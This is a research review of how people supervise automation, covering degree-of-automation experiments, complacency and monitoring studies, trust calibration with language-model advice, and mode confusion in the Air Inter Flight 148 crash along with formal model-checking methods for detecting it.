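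Both systems handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six. When the automation missed a conflict, students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve it, a difference of about half a standard deviation. But the share of missed conflicts that students resolved did not differ significantly. A 12-second delay might matter much more when two aircraft are close together than when the conflict is still several minutes away.

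The cause of the delay isn't clear, because Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness. Students with the less automated system had resolved conflicts by hand throughout the experiment, so they had more practice at the action the failures required. They also made more false alarms, intervening when aircraft would have passed safely, so they may have been faster partly because they were more willing to intervene. Either explanation could account for the delay even if both groups understood the traffic equally well.

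The experiment does not test the whole lumberjack effect either, because Griffiths and colleagues did not measure routine conflict detection. Workload was slightly lower with more automation, as the theory predicts, but the difference was not significant. With only two systems, the experiment can't show whether the loss is sudden or gradual.

Some other results do not fit well with the idea that automation simply makes people relax and stop paying attention. Griffiths and colleagues paused the task every three minutes to ask students about their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. Students were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload or fatigue had risen above their own average, and more likely when their trust had risen. In an earlier experiment by the same group, rising trust made people slower with the more automated system, but the new experiment did not replicate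 this. Griffiths and colleagues suggested that trust might sometimes reflect a better sense of what the automation will get right, which would help people know where to look.

### Longer waits between interventions

A machine that does more of a job usually needs people less often, so the degree of automation is easy to confuse with the involvement interval. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a thesis experiment, varied the two separately. Thirty people controlled a simulation while monitoring a gauge, at five levels of automation and with the automation running for between 0 and 100 per cent of the time. The level of automation affected situation awareness and performance more than the share of time did. The share of time mainly affected workload and how well people monitored the gauge.

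Intervals may still matter, because switching automation on and off is different from changing how long a person waits before having to act. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) varied this wait in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve volunteers supervised an autopilot on a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes. Whenever the autopilot made a significant change to the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, they had to compare it with the previous change. They marked the autopilot's action as correct if both changes went in the same direction, and as incorrect otherwise.

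The time between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers made short waits the most common so that people could not become steadily more certain that a change was about to happen. Otherwise, people could have responded faster after a long wait because they were expecting a change.

Participants reacted more slowly after longer waits, but the effect was small. If the statistical model's figures are in seconds, reactions were about a quarter of a second slower after the longest wait than after the shortest. About 90 per cent of answers were correct, and longer waits had no credible effect on accuracy. However, the researchers left out the roughly 10 per cent of trials in which participants gave no answer, so the accuracy analysis would not show whether people missed more changes after long waits.

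Eye tracking showed that after longer waits, people moved their eyes less often and looked at each place for longer, as though they had stopped actively searching the display. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, a common sign of declining vigilance, but their reactions did not slow. Waiting for something to do and spending a long time on a task may therefore affect supervisors differently, even though both happen together on a long flight.

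The experiment's task differed greatly from taking over an aircraft after twenty uneventful minutes. Participants didn't have to diagnose a fault or regain control, and the longest wait was just over a minute and a half. The results support the idea that waiting reduces readiness, but they can't be used to estimate the delay after an hour.

### Professional crews in a nuclear control room

Most of these experiments used students who had learned the task the same day. In a 2018 reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether such results could guide the design of complex workplaces. They later tested the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), using eight licensed three-person nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the systems of an entire plant.

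The crews used a computerised system to carry out operating procedures. In one condition they did the steps by hand, and in three others the computer took over progressively more of the work. Each scenario began with a test of the plant's pressure-relief valves, and one of them stuck open. The crew could stop the leak by closing another valve, the block valve. A new disturbance and, later, an automatic reactor shutdown each reopened the faulty valve.

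Jamieson and Skraaning found that more automation did not significantly affect how quickly or how well crews responded, and it did not reduce their workload. The crews' situation awareness increased, contrary to what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested their theory, because the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. Their theory concerns what happens when the support itself disappears or gives wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong step. A working system for managing faults might well help crews handle a stuck valve, and more automation might help even more.

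This is their strongest objection, but the experiment is still relevant. Skraaning and Jamieson later explained that the stuck valve stopped the automation because the conditions for the next step in the procedure were not met, so the crew did have to deal with a situation the automation couldn't handle. The experiment did not test whether the crew would have noticed the automation carrying out the wrong step, and failures that let the automation continue are probably harder to detect than failures that stop it.

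Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance. Without that measure, we cannot tell whether automation helped the crews in normal operation but hurt them when something failed. This limits what we can conclude about the overall trade-off, but it does not count against the finding that more automation did not noticeably harm the crews' response to the fault.

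The argument about situation awareness is harder to resolve. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that knowing a valve is important is different from knowing whether it is open. Endsley added in a 2024 commentary that a questionnaire given after a scenario might capture what operators had worked out by then, rather than what they knew when the fault occurred.

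Skraaning and Jamieson defended the questionnaire in a rejoinder the same year. They argued that the valve fault recurred throughout the scenario, so operators did not have to recall an isolated event, and that pausing a realistic simulation to ask questions would have disrupted the work. They had based the questionnaire on an earlier eye-tracking method, whose scores had correlated moderately with a more established test of awareness. That correlation supports the questionnaire only indirectly. The reported increase in awareness is therefore weak evidence that automation helped crews follow what was happening, but it does not support the opposite conclusion.

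Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these reports too little weight, especially since the questions addressed the theory so directly. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the ratings might reflect unfamiliar technology or a dislike of automation. Either could be true. The ratings can still serve as a warning, but they don't measure how people perform.

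With only eight crews, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average effect is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the effect across crews. Many effects that matter in practice are smaller. Jamieson and Skraaning had answered this objection by adding data from two more scenarios, and still found no effect on response time (*p* = .78) or task performance (*p* = .70). They put the power of this larger analysis, its chance of detecting a real effect, at 94 per cent. Power depends on the size of the effect, so this result makes a large loss unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

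### What counts as an automation failure

The disagreement over the valve led to a wider one about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had measured the effects of automation failure without ever properly defining it. A definition limited to broken components of the automation leaves out many events in which the automation works as designed but people still get into trouble, while a definition that includes anything unexpected is too broad to explain much.

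One proposed classification has three main kinds of failure caused by automation. An elementary failure is a fault in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power. In a systemic failure, the automation may be working as intended but receives wrong information from a sensor, conflicts with another automated system, or meets conditions it wasn't designed for. An interaction breakdown results from a poor match between the automation and its users, for example when a display hides which mode is active. The classification separately lists mistakes by people and organisations, such as switching automation off by accident.

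Their article drew 15 commentaries. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a complementary classification based on the kinds of mental work people do, from using practised skills to following rules to reasoning about unfamiliar problems. They also argued that, to an operator, any loss of the automation's support is an automation failure, regardless of what engineers call it. By that standard, the crews in the nuclear simulator experienced an automation failure.

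Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, was more doubtful about the concept of automation failure. The more of a workplace researchers include in "the system", the harder it is to attribute a failure to the automation. Chiou also worried that people could use the labels to blame operators, even if Skraaning and Jamieson did not intend this. The two researchers reworded parts of the classification in response.

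Unlike Wickens and colleagues, Endsley agreed with Skraaning and Jamieson that the valve event represented many real automation failures. But Endsley objected that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure. Shayne Loft, who later worked on Griffiths's air traffic experiment, raised much the same concern. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted that this evidence was missing and said they were running simulator experiments on systemic failures to obtain it. Until such results exist, researchers can use the classification to find gaps in the research, but not to predict which failures people will miss.

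Automation failures in experiments are fairly different from those in the field. Another commentary, on driving research, sorted 93 failures from published experiments and found that only two were systemic. Loft observed that laboratory automation, including Loft's own, usually fails at random and at a fixed rate, so participants can learn only how often it fails. In the field, people often learn which conditions cause trouble and can prepare for them. Experiments could therefore exaggerate the losses that experienced operators would suffer. But most experiments also include several failures in one session, and people tend to get better at detecting failures after the first. Operators get no such warning in workplaces where automation almost never fails, so experiments could equally underestimate their losses.

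Part of the remaining dispute is over whether the lumberjack effect is a universal prediction or a probabilistic one. Skraaning and Jamieson read it as universal, so it ought to hold for professionals in realistic settings and loses credibility when it doesn't. Endsley described more automation as raising the chance of out-of-the-loop problems, by an amount that depends on competing tasks, displays and training. On Endsley's reading, one null result from eight crews is only weak evidence against the effect. That reading also makes the effect less useful to a designer, who needs to know whether it will occur in a particular control room.

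Some of Endsley's criticisms of the nuclear experiment were unsound. Endsley doubted the situation awareness result because the confidence intervals for the conditions overlapped, but that is not a valid test when each crew works under every condition, as they did here. Skraaning and Jamieson also rejected the suggestion that the crews had nothing else to attend to, since the crews were dealing with several developing problems at once. Endsley's better point was that another stuck valve would hardly have surprised the crews after the first scenario. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that many crews still struggled to find the solution, which shows that the fault was hard to manage but not that it was unexpected.

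Neither side has an experiment that would settle the matter. Such an experiment would have professionals use several degrees of automation, on both sides of the point where the machine starts choosing actions. It would measure their routine work, then have the automation itself do something wrong when they did not expect it. A study of 20 experienced air traffic controllers by Metzger and Parasuraman came fairly close, although it did not measure situation awareness. The controllers did better with a working aid for detecting conflicts than without one. When the aid was unreliable, they tended to do worse than by hand, but the difference was not significant (*p* = .14). Endsley counted this as support for the lumberjack effect, while the 2014 meta-analysis, which treated non-significant differences as ties, had recorded it as no effect.

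## Experiments on how reliable the automation is

Metzger and Parasuraman varied how reliable the controllers' aid was, but not how much of the job it did. Many experiments on complacency likewise keep the division of work between person and machine fixed, and vary only how often, or how regularly, the machine fails.

### Watching gauges while flying

In the standard experiment, people do several tasks at once, one of which is automated. In a simple flight simulation, participants keep a drifting target centred with a joystick, pump fuel between tanks, and supervise automation that watches four gauges. When a pointer strays, the automation usually detects and corrects the malfunction, but sometimes it fails to, and the participant has to notice and press a key. Researchers compare how many of these failures people catch with how many malfunctions they catch when they monitor the gauges without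 automation. If they do well without automation and badly with it, the difficulty of reading the gauges can't be the only reason they miss failures.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used this method in two experiments with 40 people. For some participants, the automation caught the same share of malfunctions throughout. For others, its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose automation varied.

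*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what was probably the first of these experiments. Twenty-four adults each completed twelve ten-minute blocks with 16 malfunctions per block. The automation caught 14 of the 16 (87.5 per cent) at high reliability and nine (56.25 per cent) at low reliability. After the fourth block, people whose automation alternated between the two levels caught more than 80 per cent of its failures, while the detection rate of people whose automation stayed at one level remained low. The two groups had done about equally well by hand. They also did about equally well at steering and managing fuel, so the better monitors had not neglected their other work.

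Whether the constant level was high or low made no significant difference. Parasuraman and Bahri's team had expected consistency to matter, because people may form a view of a device early on and stop revising it if they never see a reason to. But they were surprised that the level had no effect. There were probably six people at each constant level, so they could easily have missed one. *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance In Simulated Flight Tasks* (2018), however, found that people in a similar simulation monitored worse when the automation was 90 per cent reliable than when it was 50 per cent reliable.

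For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automated monitoring but left on the green light that indicated all was well. People who were used to constant reliability then caught more malfunctions than before, but never did as well as the other group. Complacency can therefore outlast the conditions that produced it, at least for a while.

### One failure after a long run of successes

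Automation that misses one malfunction in eight would be too unreliable to use in a cockpit, so in a 1996 experiment Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. People doing all three flight tasks were less likely to notice the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies for *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. In one, the system failed only once in three sessions. They found that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and that monitoring got worse as people gained experience with the system. It was also worse when the displays were harder to interpret. This last result matters for predictions about autonomy, because a machine that takes on harder work is often harder to check.

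These designs measure the first-failure effect, in which people respond worst to the first failure after a run of successes. They respond better once they have seen that the system can fail and what a failure looks like.

The drawback is that each person can have only one first failure, so the experiment records only once whether they catch it. Suppose that 80 per cent of people catch a failure at moderate reliability and only 50 per cent catch it at very high reliability. An experiment with 20 people in each group would have no better than an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Experiments on realistic failure rates therefore need many participants to give precise results.

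### Attention as the common cause

In a 1993 experiment, people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. This is hard to explain if complacency is a character flaw or if trust alone makes people stop looking, because they should have stopped looking here too.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias both arise largely from how people allocate attention. Someone with several tasks takes attention from the one that seems to need it least, and when automation is reliable, that seems to be the automated task. Each time the person skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one seems safer. This continues until a failure is obvious enough to interrupt it. Workload, personality and the automation's track record all affect how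 fast this happens. The account also covers people who look at the right display but don't take in what it shows.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias among experts as well as novices. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. This makes sense if the cause is limited attention, since an expert whose other tasks take up all their attention has none left for a gauge. Experts may still be less affected than novices, because they may find the other tasks easier or know which conditions make a failure likely.

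Pilots' own incident reports fit the account too. In *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron (2019) reviewed an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992. The most common problem with situation awareness was failure to monitor, most often because another task distracted the pilot. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common category. However, pilots may find it easier to admit that they were busy than that they trusted the automation too much, or they may not know which was the cause.

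Personality also seems to affect how well people monitor automation, though perhaps not through trust. Gawron described an experiment in which 40 students filled in a "complacency potential" questionnaire, with questions such as whether cash machines save time. Those with high scores were worse at noticing automation failures. But they were also worse at the manual tracking task, which they should have done better if they had shifted attention to it from the gauges. Complacency scores also correlated strongly (.71) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. The complacency questionnaire may partly measure how prone people are to lapses of attention in general.

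The evidence on whether trust reduces monitoring is mixed. Bailey and Scerbo found that as reliability rose, trust rose and monitoring declined. This does not show that trust caused the decline, because reliability could have affected each separately. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, which apparently covers the same two studies, gives somewhat better evidence, because people who reported more trust in automation were also worse monitors overall. But in the 2018 experiment that compared 50 and 90 per cent reliability, trust had little apparent effect on monitoring. Supervisors' reported trust in a system is therefore a poor measure of whether they check it.

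Supervisors' minds may wander for reasons unrelated to how reliable the automation is. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) predicted that people's minds would wander more often when they supervised more reliable automation, but this did not happen with its 16 volunteers, all from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Mind wandering did affect how engaged they were in the task.

### Rare events without any trust

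Rarity alone can make people miss more of what they are looking for, even when they have no automation to trust. In 2005 the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners search bags. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

Some of this is what a sensible observer would do with ambiguous evidence. A twitching pointer may be a fault or just noise, and if faults are rare, it is probably noise. Signal detection theory, which treats detection as a decision under uncertainty, makes this precise. Let *p* be the probability of a fault, and let *d′* measure how well the display separates faults from noise. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, and the evidence is normally distributed with equal spread in both cases, the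 best observer will detect

*Φ(d′/2 − ln((1 − p)/p) ÷ d′)*

of the faults, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a fairly clear display (*d′* = 2), the observer should catch 84 per cent of faults if half of the cases are faults, 46 per cent if a tenth are, and only 10 per cent if a hundredth are. The observer is equally attentive each time, but demands stronger evidence before reporting a fault.

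If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best detection rate at one fault in a hundred returns to 84 per cent. A drop in detection is therefore worrying mainly when misses are serious and people don't adjust for that. The calculation also suggests that detection rates are a flawed measure of complacency. Failures are rarer in a more reliable system, so detection would fall somewhat even if people looked at the gauges as often as ever.

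Parasuraman and Bahri's team found that supervisors whose automation left them only two failures per block did about as well as those who faced seven, so the advantage of variable reliability in their main comparison did not come from seeing more failures. No such control exists for much rarer failures, where rarity and trust probably act together.

### How much checking would have been right

As Moray and Inagaki objected, the complacency experiments seldom established how often people should have looked at the gauges. The instructions in the 1992 experiment support this objection. The researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. Someone who rarely glanced at the gauges was following the first instruction but disobeying the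 second. The computer also corrected any fault that nobody noticed within ten seconds, so missing one had little visible effect.

Recording where people look measures their monitoring more directly. If someone missed a fault because they never looked at the gauge, a researcher can compare how often they looked with a standard, such as the sampling model for the flight simulation. If they looked at the gauge and still missed the fault, telling them to check more often may not help. In Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, controllers who missed a conflict when their aid failed had looked at the radar less than when they worked by hand, while controllers who caught it had not. This supports the attention account in a group of experienced professionals, though looking less is only complacent if they looked less than they should have.

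Reliability also needs to be measured separately for alarms and silences, because they can warrant different amounts of checking. Suppose an aid examines 1,000 images, of which 100 contain a threat, and correctly classifies 90 per cent of the images with a threat and 90 per cent of those without. It raises 180 alarms, of which 90 are genuine, and stays silent on 820 images, of which 10 contain a threat. Checking an alarm changes the answer half the time, while checking a silence changes it once in 82 times. A person who checks every alarm and almost no silences is therefore using the aid sensibly, even though they will make errors of omission.

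In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) meta-analysed earlier experiments and found that people broadly follow this logic. As alarms became more trustworthy, people more often followed them without checking (regression slope .74), and as silences became more trustworthy, people more often relied on them without checking (.89). Cross-checking fell with slopes of −.52 for alarms and −.90 for silences, though the difference between these two slopes was not quite significant (*p* = .08). If the slopes apply to raw percentages, a ten-point rise in the trustworthiness of silence comes with a nine-point fall in how often people check it.

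To find out whether people cut back too much on checking automation, Schuler tested 125 people who had to keep a target centred while an aid searched images for threats. Schuler calculated the best response to each level of reliability, given that checking the images interfered with tracking. With feedback after every trial, people's behaviour moved towards that optimum. In follow-up work, people gave up some accuracy at detecting threats to spend more time on tracking, which might have counted as complacency in a traditional experiment.

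This is the best reason to doubt that reliability itself makes people careless. But Schuler cautioned that the proposed optimum still needs validation. Participants also learned promptly whether they had been right, whereas someone supervising very reliable automation may go months without finding out that a skipped check mattered, and so has much less feedback to learn from.

### Wrong advice from AI

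When a system gives advice, researchers can measure reliance case by case. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends counting both how often people accept right advice and how often they override wrong advice. Either measure alone is misleading. If an AI gives 90 right answers in 100, a user who accepts all 100 gets 90 right but catches no errors. A more suspicious user corrects five of the ten errors, which is better oversight, but also replaces ten right answers with wrong ones and so gets only 85 right.

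Researchers can measure trust calibration, the match between trust and actual performance, by asking people how likely an answer is to be right and comparing their estimates with how often such answers are right. Mark Steyvers and colleagues did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a language model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own uncertainty, people judged the accuracy of the answers better.

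In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how 308 participants relied on a language model's answers. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Bansal and colleagues had found the same problem with earlier AI in a 2021 study, cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, and did not make the human-AI team more accurate than showing only the AI's answer and its confidence.

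Faulty automation can mislead specialists too. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians, all trained in using AI, six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians got sound advice throughout, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73 per cent. The trial had no group without AI, so part of that gap may come from the loss of good advice rather than the harm done by bad advice. It also didn't vary how often the AI was wrong over a long period, so it provides little evidence about what happens as errors get rarer.

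On this evidence, overtrust grows most clearly with fluency. A persuasive explanation widens the gap between trust and performance because it raises trust whether or not the answer is right. Greater accuracy can narrow that gap. For example, if accuracy rises from 70 to 95 per cent and people's estimate of it rises from 85 to 95, they no longer overtrust the system, though they will probably override fewer errors. The experiments don't show whether overtrust grows or shrinks with each new generation of language models, because none of them tested the same users on models of very different accuracy.

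Bailey and Scerbo's participants got worse at monitoring a highly reliable system the longer they used it, while Schuler's participants used their aid more sensibly with practice. A plausible reason for the difference is feedback. Someone who asks a language model for a recipe finds out whether it works when they cook it, but someone who asks for a summary of a long contract may never learn that it left out a clause.

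Studies of AI also face the old difficulty of saying how much checking is enough. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to sort reported AI incidents, counting a case as overreliance if, among other things, people trusted a system "without adequate verification or oversight". That is a reasonable way to sort incidents, but it sets no standard for "adequate".

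### When people trust too little

People often underestimate a reliable but imperfect aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) attributes this to a belief that machines should be perfect, which leads people to give too much weight to a single error. It also cites research by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that an aid less than about 70 to 75 per cent reliable may be worse than none. Ignoring such an aid is good judgement, but people who ignore one above that range may be rejecting correct answers.

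Trust can also stay low after a system has improved. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation* (2025), one group used automation that became more reliable and another used automation that became less reliable. Both groups received immediate feedback on their own performance. The automation's initial reliability affected trust, but trust then fell in both groups. Feedback evidently doesn't guarantee that trust will match reliability, perhaps because it makes each error more noticeable.

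Drops in reliability are more dangerous if nobody announces them. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* (2026) proposes a way to measure how quickly people notice. Using data from a task in which people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid, it defines a threshold as the loss of reliability at which people have a 50 per cent chance of reporting a failure within a given period. If half of an aid's users reported a failure within that period after its reliability fell from 95 to 75 per cent, the threshold would be 20 percentage points. An average trust rating can hide slow detection, since people may rate a system's past performance sensibly and still be slow to notice that it has changed.

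Experiments by Victor Riley, described by Gawron, found signs of both too little and too much trust in automation. Students could choose whether to let automation sort characters into letters and numbers. Only 35 per cent used it in normal conditions, and 50 per cent when they were busy. Use did not fall after the automation failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

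## Mode confusion in cockpits and cars: surveys, simulators and formal models

A supervisor who checks the automation often and doesn't overtrust it can still be wrong about what it is set to do. The crew of Air Inter Flight 148 may have made this mistake before their Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg on the night of 20 January 1992, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

### "33" or "3.3"

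The aircraft was approaching the airport on autopilot, and the captain had worked out from the approach chart that it should descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The A320's autopilot accepted either a flight path angle or a vertical speed, and pilots used the same knob and display window for both. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account of the accident by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet a minute as "-33".

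These settings produce very different descents. A knot is about 101.3 feet a minute, so at the aircraft's ground speed of about 170 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses

*170 × 101.3 × tan 3.3° ≈ 990 feet a minute.*

At a slower approach speed of about 137 knots, it loses 800 feet a minute, the figure the French investigators used for comparison. Flight 148 descended at 3,300 feet a minute, on a slope of about 11 degrees, and hit the mountain about a minute after starting down.

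The flight recorders did not store which of the two modes was active, so the investigators simulated the descent in both and compared the results with the data they had. In angle mode, even the steepest setting, 9.9 degrees, produced a descent rate of only about 3,050 feet a minute. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) concluded from this and other evidence that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical-speed mode.

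It is much less certain what the crew believed, so Flight 148 is a good illustration of mode confusion but not a proven case of it. The investigators thought it "quite probable" that the crew had the wrong mode in mind. The captain might have forgotten to change mode, or pressed an identical button nearby that switched the altitude display to metres. They gave the same rating to the possibility that the captain knew vertical-speed mode was active and mechanically entered the digits from the briefing, which would be a slip but not mode confusion. They considered a fault in the control panel not very probable. The FAA wrote that the investigators had called the mode error "highly probable", which is stronger than the investigators' own wording.

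Whichever explanation is right, the crew did not notice the steep descent in time, and the displays gave them little help. The digits in the window were three times as large as the label showing the mode. The main flight display showed the heading, altitude and speed that the pilots had selected, but not the vertical speed or angle. The needle of the vertical speed indicator stopped at 2,000 feet a minute, and beyond that the pilots had to read a number, which turned amber. The crossed bars that guide a pilot were centred, which normally means that all is well, because the aircraft was following its settings. Air Inter had not fitted a ground proximity warning system.

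Both pilots were also concentrating on lining up with the approach course. When the captain noticed the rising airspeed, 28 seconds before impact, he extended the airbrakes but apparently did not look for the cause. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's investigators thought he probably did not look because the crew were almost totally confident that the autopilot would do what they believed they had asked. Mode confusion may therefore have started a descent that weak monitoring allowed to continue.

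Pilots testing the A320 before its certification had not found this problem. Observers recorded 97 crew errors in 50 flights and 20 simulator sessions, but took none of the errors as evidence of misleading modes. From reported incidents, the investigators estimated that crews made mode errors of this kind, and failed to notice them for some time, about once in 100,000 flying hours. At that rate, 70 two-hour test flights would have had only about a 1-in-700 chance of including one. The true rate was probably higher, because crews do not report every incident, but test flights would still have been a poor way to find the problem.

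### Changes that nobody commanded

The investigators found that Flight 148's autopilot stayed in the same mode throughout the last turn and the descent. But it could have changed mode without a command. At the aircraft's flap setting, an airspeed of 204 knots would have made the autopilot abandon the selected vertical speed and enter either "open descent" or "open climb", depending on the altitude selected on the control panel. The aircraft was flying at about 190 knots when it crashed, so it never reached this limit.

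A change like this protects the aircraft but makes the mode harder for the crew to track. The pilots have to know that the limit exists and depends on the flaps, and that an altitude they set earlier determines what happens next. They may not have pressed a button for some time before the change, so nothing they are doing prompts them to look for a new mode.

A pilot's command to change one setting can also change another. On the A320, choosing to steer by heading also selected descent by vertical speed, and choosing to steer by track over the ground also selected descent by angle. Air Inter's procedure was to select track and angle before the final turn. The investigators suggested that the captain might have put this off because the controller was giving headings, which were easier to follow in heading mode. If so, a sensible choice about steering changed the meaning of the number the captain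 later entered to control the descent.

For *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation*, Sarter and Woods asked airline pilots to describe specific incidents with the flight management system, the computer that manages the route and guides the autopilot. They also watched other pilots train for aircraft that had one. Training gave pilots the basic knowledge to make the system work, especially in standard situations. But pilots reported that in ordinary service it surprised them by changing mode on reaching a target, such as a selected altitude, or to protect the aircraft. Even pilots with considerable experience of the system sometimes had trouble keeping track of what it was doing.

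In an experiment published in 1994, Sarter and Woods tested whether this reflected gaps in pilots' knowledge. They put 20 airline pilots through a simulated flight designed around the difficulties that pilots had described. The participants generally managed routine tasks well but did worse in unusual situations with little time. For example, when they had to abandon a take-off at low speed, most did not disconnect the automatic throttle, which could then have increased the power again. Some could explain how a function worked but did not apply that knowledge when they needed it. More training on how the system works would therefore solve only part of the problem.

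In 1997 Sarter and Woods published a survey of 167 pilots of the A320, which was more automated than the aircraft in their earlier work. In 2000 they published a full simulation of A320 flights. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred, but pilots had more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggested this might be because the system was more autonomous and its parts more closely linked. This is some of the best evidence that, as automation advances, mode confusion changes from giving a wrong command to failing to stop something the automation has started.

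The surveys are better at showing what kinds of confusion occur than how often it occurs. They rely on pilots noticing and remembering surprises, so they miss cases where a pilot had the wrong mode in mind and never found out. The simulator studies avoid this problem, but the researchers chose situations likely to cause trouble, so their failure rates do not apply to an average flight.

The difficulties also outlasted the first generation of these aircraft. AeroSafety World (2008) quoted a working group of US regulators and industry representatives as saying that design and training had improved greatly over the previous decade. Incident reports still suggested that crews had trouble using the automation.

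### Comparing the machine with the user's model of it

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* distinguishes three ways to lose track of a mode: misidentifying the current mode, failing to understand how the system behaves in it, and failing to predict what the system will do. Engineers can look for some of these problems before anyone flies the aircraft by describing both the machine and its user's understanding of it as sets of states, with rules for moving between them.

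An imaginary autopilot has two modes, Hold and Climb, and one button that switches between them. It also changes from Climb to Hold by itself when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude. The pilot knows what the button does but does not know about the automatic change.

| Event | Autopilot's mode | Mode the pilot believes is active |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Hold | Hold |
| Pilot presses the button to climb | Climb | Climb |
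| Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | Hold | Climb |
| Pilot presses the button to level off | Climb | Hold |

After the third event, the pilot is wrong about the mode but the aircraft is level, so no harm has been done yet. The pilot then presses the button to level off, which makes the aircraft climb.

There are four possible pairs of actual and believed mode. The two match in two of the pairs, and the question is whether any sequence of events can lead to either of the others. In general, if *m* is the machine's mode and *u* is the mode that the user believes is active,

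*mode confusion is possible if the system can reach any pair (m, u) in which m ≠ u.*

Engineers can check by hand whether a user's belief about the mode could differ from the actual mode when there are only two modes, but not for a real autopilot. Ten independent on-off settings have 1,024 combinations, and pairing each actual combination with each one the user might believe in gives more than a million pairs. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) proposed having a computer do the search by model checking, which explores every state the system can reach and reports a sequence of events that leads to a mismatch.

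In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) applied model checking to the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. As the aircraft neared its assigned altitude, the autopilot entered a capture mode to level off. If the pilot adjusted the climb at that moment, the autopilot left the capture mode and the aircraft could climb through the assigned altitude. Crews had already encountered this problem in a flight simulator. The model checker found the sequence using a description of the autopilot and a plausible model of what pilots believed about it.

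In the same year, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann described a similar method that also checks for other mismatches. A user might be able to trigger a mode change they don't know exists, or might expect a change that the machine will not make. Giving the imaginary autopilot separate buttons for Hold and Climb would remove the worst consequence of the pilot's mistake. The pilot could still be wrong about the current mode, but pressing Hold would always level the aircraft.

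The results depend on how well the model represents what users believe. An engineer can derive it from training manuals, but pilots may remember something different, and interviews may capture one pilot's misunderstandings and miss another's. Pilots who understand the machine correctly can still make slips. If Flight 148's captain understood both modes but forgot to press the button, a model checker would find the problem only if the engineers had included forgotten button presses in the analysis. The search can show that confusion is possible, but not how often it will happen.

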